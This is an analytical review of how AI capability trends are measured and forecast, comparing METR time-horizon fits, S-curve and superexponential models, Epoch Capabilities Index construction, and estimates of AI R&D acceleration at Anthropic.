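Levels can be this uncertain while the slope holds because many errors affect every model alike. A simple way to write the errors is

ln(measured h) = c + (1 + d)·ln(true h) + e.

The constant c is an error that all models share, so it does not change the slope. The error d grows with task length, and the error e is specific to one model. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon because all models share much of the error. For example, an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon.

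The error d makes the measured growth rate 1 + d times the true rate, so even a small error can matter. For example, if the times for hour-long tasks are 1.6 times too high relative to the times for tasks a hundredth as long, measured growth is about 10% too fast.

Kwa and colleagues may have found a much larger error of this kind. They applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suggest that the time estimates supplied with SWE-bench Verified, which assume an engineer who knows the code, may be too low, especially for the easier fixes. That would shorten the horizons of weaker models most and make growth look too fast. But this would explain the whole difference only if the estimates understated the time for a short fix by a factor ten times as large as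 for a fix that takes ten times as long, so other causes probably contributed.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people set the times on harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which would slow measured growth instead. Noise in the human times would speed it up, because METR found that this noise had little influence on horizons before Opus 4.5 but may have greatly inflated the one for Opus 4.6. A calculation using only GPT-4, at about four minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours in February 2026, shows roughly how large these effects could be.

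| Assumption | Doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons are correct as measured | 7.5 | 141 days |
| Typical engineers need twice the recorded time on the longest tasks | 8.5 | 125 days |
| Noise in human times means the Opus 4.6 horizon should be 40% lower | 6.8 | 157 days |

Changing only the newest horizon would usually move a line through all the models less than this. ErnestScribbler's variations moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but they all used the same tasks. METR's January revision changed the tasks, and the doubling time since 2023 moved by 21%. Task selection can change the line's slope because the horizons of weak and strong models depend largely on different tasks. GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes and Opus 4.6's on tasks of several hours, so an error in one group doesn't cancel an error in the other.

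Errors in the newest horizons matter most when the trend is measured over a short period. Lowering the last horizon by 40% removes about three-quarters of a doubling. If growth is measured from the first model to the last, this reduces the growth rate by 10% over the 7.5 doublings since GPT-4, but by 22% over a single year of doubling every 3.6 months. Estimates of a recent speed-up therefore depend heavily on the horizons for which METR has the fewest human timings.

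## Rival curves fitted to the same AI data

Other researchers have accepted METR's test results and asked which curve fits them best. Their answers range from growth that is already levelling off to growth that keeps accelerating. Much of the disagreement comes from how they fitted and scored the curves.

### An S-curve through 15 models

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons, in minutes, of 15 frontier models that METR had tested on its original 170 tasks. The models ranged from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they released the paper, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors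 of about 5 and 18 minutes.

GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point, with a horizon of 137 minutes on the same tasks. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level within weeks of the paper's release.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two errors aren't comparable. Both are measured in minutes, and the logistic curve's constants were chosen to minimize that error, while METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 30% miss on GPT-5 adds 113 to the mean squared error across the 15 models, while a 30% miss on a four-minute horizon adds 0.1, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the last few models. The logistic curve also has three adjustable constants, one more than the exponential.

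METR had already considered logistic curves. According to Ge and colleagues, Kwa and colleagues estimated an inflection point far in the future. The choice of scale could explain why the two dates seem to conflict. A logistic curve's proportional growth always slows, so the curve can only bend downward on a logarithmic axis. The logged horizons bend upward from 2024, so a logistic curve fits them best when it is nearly a straight line, which puts its inflection point far in the future.

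Plotted in minutes, by contrast, the horizons rose in nearly a straight line from o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in September 2024 to the end of the series. A logistic curve is straightest around its inflection point, so fitting one to the minutes tends to put the inflection point among those models.

### Multiplying S-curves together

Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone can't rule out either shape, so they also propose a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. In their model, the time horizon h is the product of two technologies:

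h = γ₁·B(t)·(1 + γ₂·R(t))

Here B is the quality of the base model and R is the quality of its reasoning, which counts only for models with reasoning switched on. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Fitting logistic curves to both technologies puts the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning took over as base models began to run out of improvements, and growth will level off unless someone makes another breakthrough of similar size. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so the horizons measured by the time of the paper could not be used to distinguish between the two.

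They also tried exponentials and splines, which are flexible curves made by joining pieces of polynomials, for B and R.

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Logistic curves for B and R | Individual task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logged horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Splines for B and R | Individual task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
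| Exponentials for B and R | Individual task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The last row shows why these errors are not good evidence about shape. The formula with two exponentials becomes a single exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have reproduced METR's curve. Yet its error is eight times larger, presumably because Ge and colleagues fitted it to task results instead of METR's horizons.

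Their theorem covers a simpler case, in which k technologies follow logistic curves of the same steepness, with inflection points a time α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα), where α is at least 2.

Up to time zero, f grows in proportion to e^(kx), to within a factor of five. From then until its last inflection point, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²), so it keeps growing but at a falling rate. After that point, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

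The result follows because the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each technology's growth rate is 1 − σ(x − iα), where i is its place in the sequence. This is close to 1 before the technology's inflection point and close to 0 afterwards. The product's growth rate is therefore about equal to the number of technologies that have not yet passed their inflection points. This number starts at k and drops by one each time a technology passes its inflection point.

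Growth in the theorem thus slows in steps, whereas growth in the measured time horizon sped up. The theorem leaves out the 1 that the fitted model adds to reasoning, so every technology contributes from the start, even before anyone has invented it. The table compares the two versions for three technologies with inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12. With the added 1, each technology multiplies the total by 1 + 55·σ, which has little effect until about four time units before that technology's inflection point.

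| Time | Growth rate in the theorem | Growth rate with the added 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the added 1, a series of S-curves gives nearly steady exponential growth until the last curve levels off. But growth ends in both versions because both fix the number of technologies at three. Ge and colleagues recognize this and leave it to AI experts to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. They offer their model as a plausible alternative and consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

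### Four trends in ability

METR's method has the weakness of treating all tasks that take humans the same time as equally hard. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, avoids this with a two-parameter item response theory (IRT) model, in which difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time but also varies at random among tasks of the same length. The author assumed that each AI model's ability follows a trend in its release date, and estimated abilities, difficulties and the trend together using Bayesian methods, which give a range of probable values for each quantity instead of a single best fit.

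Task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need, so if ability grows linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially. The table shows when each trend reaches a one-month horizon and a 125-year horizon at 50% success, with 95% ranges. The 125-year figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has associated it with the automation of coding.

| Trend in ability | Growth in the horizon | One month | 125 years |
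|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | Superexponential, as fitted | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

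All four trends fit about equally well. The author compared them using leave-one-out cross-validation, which omits one result at a time and sums the log probabilities that each fit gives to the omitted results. The totals differed by at most about six points. This is a weak test of forecasting ability because the same AI model's other results stay in the data, so a trend can do well by describing models that METR has already tested.

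The forecasts diverge as the target horizon gets longer. The linear and quadratic trends are 10 months apart at the one-month horizon and 31 months apart at 125 years. Going from the first horizon to the second takes 10.6 doublings, which the linear trend completes in 46 months and the quadratic in 25. The author estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months for the linear trend, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1, but this figure is meaningful only if growth is exponential. The author also notes that the ranges are too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

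Another curve fitted to the data has ability reaching infinity at a finite date. The Bayesian fit started from an assumed range for that date and updated it with the data. The range barely changed, so the data contained almost no information about when, or whether, such a singularity would occur.

METR staff replied that their data went back to GPT-2 in 2019, while the post had used only results from METR's revised set of 228 tasks. One of them guessed that a linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The author then merged the old and new results and refitted all four trends, which brought their scores closer together, to within about three points.

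The longer series had a kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, that a single smooth trend could not follow well. A line with one bend was the obvious candidate, but the author did not try it, partly because the fits took so long to run. The four trends may have scored alike on this series because none of them had the right shape.

Staff and the author also disagreed about 80% horizons. A model that solves 80% of the average-difficulty tasks of a given length will solve a smaller share of all tasks of that length if their difficulty varies widely. For Claude Opus 4.5, the post's model gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but only about 5 minutes on tasks picked at random. METR's figure was 42 minutes. The author had claimed that METR's method ignored the variation in difficulty. Staff replied that METR fits its curves to easy and hard tasks together,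 so the variation already makes the curves shallower, and the author withdrew part of the claim.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. They suspected that the post's model had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real variation in difficulty, which would make random tasks look more unpredictable than they are. The dispute mainly affects the level of the trend. Switching from average to random tasks delays a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the linear trend and 11 months on the quadratic, but leaves the linear trend's doubling time unchanged.

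### Eight curves scored on later models

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared several curves, including lines with a break, on four measures of capability and ranked the curves by their hindcasts. One measure was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several sets of problems using item response theory. Another came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools.

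| Measure | First hindcast uses data up to | Best curve |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | January 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | One straight line |

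On the first three measures, reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI warns that "reasoning" is a loose label. Around the same time, developers began to use much more computing power when running models and more reinforcement learning when training them, so the fits can't show which change mattered.

WeirdML V2 may differ because developers have not trained models for such restrictive conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break. The other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, so progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

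Epoch AI tested how secure each ranking was by removing one AI model at a time, or a tenth of the series at a time if it used daily values. A curve joined the leading group if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves also did well on any one measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The broad conclusions held when it prepared the data in other ways, such as using the companies' main numbered releases instead of record-holders.

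A six-month test is too short to separate a line from a gentle upward curve. Suppose the index now rises by 14 points a year. If it continues in a straight line, it will gain 7 points in six months. If the annual rate itself rises steadily by 2.8 points each year, the index will gain 7.35 points, a difference far too small to notice amid the noise. After three years, the gains would be 42 and about 55 points.

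The separate lines also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI knew about reasoning models when it chose which fits to compare, but a forecaster in January 2024 would have had no reason to include a separate line for them. The result is good evidence that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but weaker evidence that a forecaster could have predicted the change or that the new trend will continue.

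Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both link the recent surge to reasoning, so they broadly agree about the past. The line for reasoning models implies that the time horizon will keep growing exponentially at a faster rate, while an S-curve for reasoning implies that this growth will fade. The S-curve's inflection point was in June 2026, after Epoch AI's comparison, so the data at the time could hardly have shown which fit was better.

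### A jump or a steeper slope at Anthropic

The same question came up in November 2026 about a single developer, Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR staff found most informative, so outsiders have argued mainly over scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

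Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimates, which compare Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
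| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR concludes that progress has roughly doubled in speed but would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. But a steeper fitted slope doesn't always mean a lasting change of pace. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, and halfway through one year an unusually large model adds a further 6 points all at once. A least-squares line through evenly spaced readings from that year has a slope of 24 points a year, or 1.6 times the old rate, even though the index goes back to rising by 15 points the next year.

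The most likely source of such a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of models above Anthropic's Opus family. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. But the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that account, and including the latest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. If Mythos had been only a one-time jump, later models would follow a line parallel to the old one, but their distance from the old line has kept growing.

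dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to allow for both effects. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the scores well. Researchers also need time to learn to use a better model, and the results of their work take time to appear in the next one. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio became 1.69.

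These versions give more similar current rates than their ratios suggest. dprkay puts the slope for recent Mythos models at 27 to 29 points a year, and METR's overall trend is about 29. Dividing by the ratios gives an earlier pace of about 17 points a year for dprkay and 15 for METR. Both would therefore predict a gain of nearly 30 points over the next year if the current pace continued. The forecast would fall to between 15 and 17 points only if the recent change were a pure jump, with the earlier pace resuming afterward, and dprkay notes that METR argues against that reading.

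Successively steeper lines in the index would mean superexponential growth in the time horizon, but the recent lines are fitted to few models. Without the Mythos models, dprkay finds a slope of 34.8 points a year. That slope can't last alongside a slower Mythos trend unless the smaller models soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may instead be catching up by learning from Mythos's answers, in which case their slope will flatten. dprkay also notes that the error ranges are wide enough that the apparent change in slope could be noise.

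In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist accepts the steeper slope but disputes its cause, arguing that the industry's speed-up in 2024 came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled too. Each company thus sped up once, and Anthropic's change might be the delayed effect of large-scale training in reasoning rather than the start of a process in which AI keeps speeding up its own development.

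If OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, METR's comparison period includes much of that faster progress, which could help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR instead suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Reasoning training could still be a cause, because a company can spend a larger share of the same compute on it. Readers can't check how METR weighed the two explanations because of the redactions.

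The size of the speed-up makes a large difference to forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI. METR's figures imply the same number, with a total speed-up of 1.9 times and 80% of the increase due to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model had previously given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If the total speed-up is only 1.4 times, the same 80% share gives an AI speed-up of about 1.3 times.

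The gap widens again when forecasters estimate how much AI is helping researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and the quality of algorithms, so their growth rates add. If each used to supply half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra also assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. Getting the threefold improvement from work alone would then take three squared, or nine, times as much work. For an overall speed-up of 1.4, algorithms must improve 1.8 times as fast, which would take 3.2 times as much work.

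## Single-number measures of AI capability

Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of how much AI progress has sped up rely on a point representing as much progress at 150 as at 130. If points are easier to gain at higher scores, steady progress will look like acceleration. Every other measure that forecasters plot has the same problem, including those with exact units.

### Percentages, ratings and prediction error

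A model that scores 20% on a benchmark has correctly answered twice as many questions as one that scores 10%, but the shape of score growth over time depends on which questions the test's makers chose. Suppose that models master questions one step harder each year, and that a 100-question test has 5, 10, 20, 30, 20, 10 and 5 questions at successive steps of difficulty. The yearly gain in score will increase until the fourth year and then shrink. If every step had the same number of questions, the same progress would produce a straight line.

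Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can make scores level off below 100%. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that improves from 90% to 94% has closed four-fifths of the gap it could close. At the low end, random guessing scores about 25% on a four-option test, and weak models all score zero on a very hard test. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. A flat stretch at either end of a benchmark curve is therefore weak evidence about AI in general.

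Elo ratings have no fixed ceiling, because a stronger opponent can always extend the scale. AI models can be rated from people's votes between two answers or from coding contests. As in chess, a given rating gap always means the same odds of winning, but the odds between the same two players depend on the type of contest. A player who wins 60% of games against a rival, with no draws, is 70 Elo points ahead. The same player wins 68% of best-of-five matches, a lead of 133 points. A model that wins 999 of 1,000 coding contests may write programs that are only slightly better than its rival's.

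Even in chess, ratings can become hard to interpret for the best programs. These programs draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organizers give them unbalanced openings, and the results then partly reflect skill at playing those openings. A rating can support a claim that the odds of winning one kind of contest have grown exponentially, but not a claim about skill at anything else.

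Loss, a language model's error in predicting text, is more exact and has a true zero at perfect prediction. Researchers also use perplexity, e^loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. If loss falls by 0.1 a year, perplexity falls by 9.5% a year, so loss declines linearly and perplexity exponentially. Neither shows how much better the model has become at writing software. Psychologists have the same difficulty with reaction time. They can measure it in milliseconds and it correlates with intelligence scores, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent. Loss also misses some improvements. For example, letting a model work longer on a problem can produce a better answer without changing the model's loss on ordinary text.

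### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so that it can compare models too far apart for any one test. It uses a two-parameter item response theory formula, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles).

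| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The fit does not use release dates or computing power. The original version by Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The current version gives a range of plausible values for each model and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI then sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

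The inputs are average scores on each benchmark rather than answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight without adding any information.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a linear scale. In theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150, and a change in the slope of scores over time indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch also warns that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI. For example, when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

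The best support for the spacing comes from that link. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit a formula, with the horizon in minutes:

horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58).

On the other 40%, capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R-squared of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. C is on the paper's original scale, where the horizon doubles with each increase of 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on today's scale.

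This is a good result for an index built without any information about task length. It shows that the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon have similar spacing, but it can't show that either is spaced like capability. A high correlation is also a weak test of spacing. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, yet ranks are a very poor measure of the pace of progress. If measured by rank, a company that released ten small upgrades instead of one large one would appear to advance ten times as fast.

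The spacing between capability scores depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. This assumption matters most when models are near the maximum score on an old benchmark and a new one replaces it. Suppose only two models were tested on both. They score 95% and 98.7% on the old benchmark, which has a slope of 0.21, so they are 6.6 points apart on the capability scale. They score 20% and 50% on the new one, so that gain must also equal 6.6 points.

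If 1% of the old test's answer key is wrong, the same models score about 94.1% and 97.7%, and the formula puts them only 4.7 points apart. Every later gain on the new test shrinks by the same 28%, although the new test has not changed. The real index has more models connecting its benchmarks, so one error has less effect, but the newest and hardest tests have the fewest useful scores. Ho and colleagues suspect that the index overestimates the difficulty of these tests, because few models do well on them yet.

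With a different S-shaped curve, the ECI would probably still show a broad rise, but the size of a recent acceleration could change because it depends on comparing one part of the scale with another.

### The bend in 2024

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one in 38% of cases on average, with the rate ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend using the method to flag possible changes for further investigation.

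The older scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 need particular caution, and even GPT-4, from March 2023, has a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1 in its September 2026 data. Progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 3 points a year if GPT-4's score is the central estimate, but about 7 if it is the bottom of the range. A lower score for GPT-4 alone would therefore remove much of the apparent speed-up.

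Changes in the tests could also have produced some of the bend. From 2024, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of reasoning models. Suppose knowledge improves steadily by 1 unit a year and reasoning by 3. Tests that give knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20% would show progress of 1.4 units a year. Reversing the weights would raise this to 2.6 units, about 1.9 times as much, although neither skill has sped up.

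The ECI's slopes should correct for some of this. If models tested on both old and new benchmarks differ more on the new ones, the fit can give the new benchmarks steeper slopes instead of giving newer models higher scores. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. The fitting method penalized extreme values, which pulled the slopes closer together. Without the penalty, the newer slopes are about twice as steep.

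If the newer tests are twice as steep but the index treats them as 1.5 times as steep, it overstates progress on them by a third. This error is much smaller than the 95% speed-up. But the calculation assumes a single underlying ability, so a change in the mix of skills could add to the error.

METR's time horizon may have a similar join. *METR Time Horizons* lists three sources of tasks: SWAA (short computer operations), HCAST (longer software tasks) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems). Long tasks may separate models more sharply because small differences in reliability build up over many steps. For example, two models that complete each step correctly 95% and 98% of the time would succeed on a 20-step task 36% and 67% of the time. METR's formula uses log-odds, and the gap between the two models' log-odds grows from 0.95 on one step to 1.28 on twenty.

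At a raw score of about 25%, the leading models had finished most of the SWAA tasks and were beginning to make progress on HCAST. Their scores also began to rise faster at roughly that point. METR fits a single slope to each model's results across both groups of tasks, which would also help explain why giving Claude Opus 4.6 credit for every short task lowers its estimated horizon. If the ECI and the time horizon both shifted towards sharper tests in 2024, their agreement is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it first appears.

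Epoch AI has some evidence that the acceleration was real. Its mathematics index, which uses answers to individual questions instead of averages for whole benchmarks, also accelerated. But most of the tests in that index are also from 2024 or later, so the same problem still partly applies.

Comparing models released around the same time gives stronger evidence. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, when the trend for non-reasoning models was at about 132.6. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model from the following February, scored 137.6, five points below the older o1. The older model could rank higher because the tests favoured reasoning models, but not merely because the scale was stretched towards the top, which could only exaggerate the gaps between scores.

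*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML scores into estimated human working time and finds a doubling about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A single exponential fits the whole period well, with no acceleration. This is consistent with the benchmark-mix explanation, since WeirdML keeps to one kind of task, but also with Epoch AI's view that recent training helps less on tasks with such tight restrictions.

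The jump in mathematics and coding that came with reasoning models therefore looks real. It is harder to establish how much the pace of progress increased afterwards, because the data are too sparse to determine the slopes well. Testing more old models on new benchmarks, and new models on old ones, would help, although many of those scores would be too close to 0% or 100% to be useful.

### Time horizons as rescaled scores

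The time horizon has more familiar units than the ECI, but it is closely related to a plain test score. Across the models METR has tested, each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved goes with about one doubling of the horizon:

horizon ≈ constant × 2^(score/6).

This is close to the 14 tasks per doubling in METR's set of 228. The relation is so regular because the models all attempt the same tasks. In the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability, and this is nearly true of METR's formula because it is similar.

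The relation is partly a fact about people. When several people do the same task, their times usually spread out in proportion to its typical length. Psychologists often model this with a formula such as

ln(time) = difficulty − speed.

A task one unit harder then takes everyone about 2.7 times as long. If an AI system's ability rises by equal steps on this scale, its horizon grows exponentially. A child might need 20 seconds to work out a multiplication that an adult remembers in one second, but few people would call the adult 20 times better at arithmetic. This is a reason to measure ability by the logarithm of the horizon rather than the horizon itself.

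The psychology of task times makes a linear description of AI progress reasonable, but it doesn't make an exponential one wrong. Its formula, in which the logarithm of time equals difficulty minus speed, can also be written without logarithms, as time equals e^difficulty divided by e^speed. Someone whose e^speed doubles does everything in half the time, so an employer who pays by the hour has good reason to care about e^speed.

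The exponential description has odd implications for capability as most people understand the word. METR's later estimates put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. The upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all progress from zero to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, it added 5 points, compared with 24 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and the comparison is less extreme for time horizons at 80% reliability. But any quantity that more than doubles in one step increases by more than its entire previous value. People accept this for transistor counts because the number of transistors is the quantity being measured. If they find it absurd for AI capability, they probably don't think of capability as proportional to minutes of human work.

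The definition of the horizon can even change which curve fits best. Instead of a fixed 50% success rate, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the task length at which a model becomes less reliable than the people METR timed. Write the log-odds of success as a − b·ln(t) for both the model and the people. The two lines cross where

ln(t) = (a_model − a_human) / (b_model − b_human).

At first, the models did better than people on short tasks, but the models' success rate fell more steeply as tasks got longer. Suppose the models' advantage on one-minute tasks stays at 1 while the difference in steepness shrinks by 0.1 a year.

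| Year | Difference in steepness | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 12 minutes |
| 1 | 0.3 | 28 minutes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 hours |
| 3 | 0.1 | 15 days |
| 4 | 0 | Infinite |

Steady improvement leads to an infinite horizon in year 4. This means the model has become more reliable than the people it is compared with at every task length, not that its ability is infinite. In METR's data, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the usual 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. An AIC comparison gave the hyperbolic curve 99% of the weight for the human-relative horizon and 45% for the usual one.

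The 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because the result is sensitive to which models are included and the analysis leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3. METR also doubts that its human results show what people can do on long tasks, since it gave participants only weak incentives to persist. With more determined participants, the projected date at which this horizon becomes infinite would be later.

### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

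METR's formula assumes that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Fithian and Drew Nguyen tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible rising curve, f:

log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t).

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, α is an AI system's ability, and β is a slope that all systems and tasks share. A fuller version gives each task its own difficulty, so two half-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. It also treats repeated attempts at the same task as correlated, because they usually have the same result.

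The fitted curve is nearly flat for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes and fairly straight elsewhere, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Fithian left out groups of related tasks, refitted it to the others and predicted the missing results. Both versions of the curve beat a straight-line formula on all 12 measures of accuracy, though some of the differences were small. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curve and the straight-line formula gave almost the same predictions.

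Steady progress in ability can look like a sudden jump in time horizon if difficulty rises slowly over some range of task lengths. Suppose difficulty rises by 1 unit with each doubling of task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by 0.2 units per doubling. A system that gains one unit of ability every six months would go from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon in under five months. If difficulty rose by 1 unit per doubling throughout, the same increase would take almost two years.

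However, this doesn't explain the 2024 bend in METR's published chart. METR's published horizons follow the new ability estimates, α, almost exactly, with an R-squared of 0.996 after rescaling. They match α more closely than the new horizons because results on all the tasks influence METR's fit, so the flat stretch has little effect on its overall level. On a logarithmic axis, METR's chart is therefore close to a chart of ability labeled in minutes. The bend could still come from the join between short and long tasks, because the new analysis gives every task the same β.

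In other fields, task length may be a poor guide to difficulty for AI. Fithian notes that METR found only a weak link between the two for questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. A curve fit would still give a 50% horizon in those fields, but a longer horizon might be little help in predicting which tasks the system could do.

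### One ability or several

The ECI also assumes that one number can describe a model. Benchmark results give this some support, because models that do well at coding also tend to do well at other things. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. If a shared upward trend accounts for three-quarters of the variation in each benchmark's scores, the scores will have a correlation of 0.75 even if nothing else connects the benchmarks. Correlations among models released within a few months of each other would be better evidence of a common ability.

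Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of benchmarks that account for the most variation in models' scores. In the strongest combination, every listed benchmark had a positive weight, and the combination accounted for about half the variation. The next was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at operating computers and completing multi-step jobs but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

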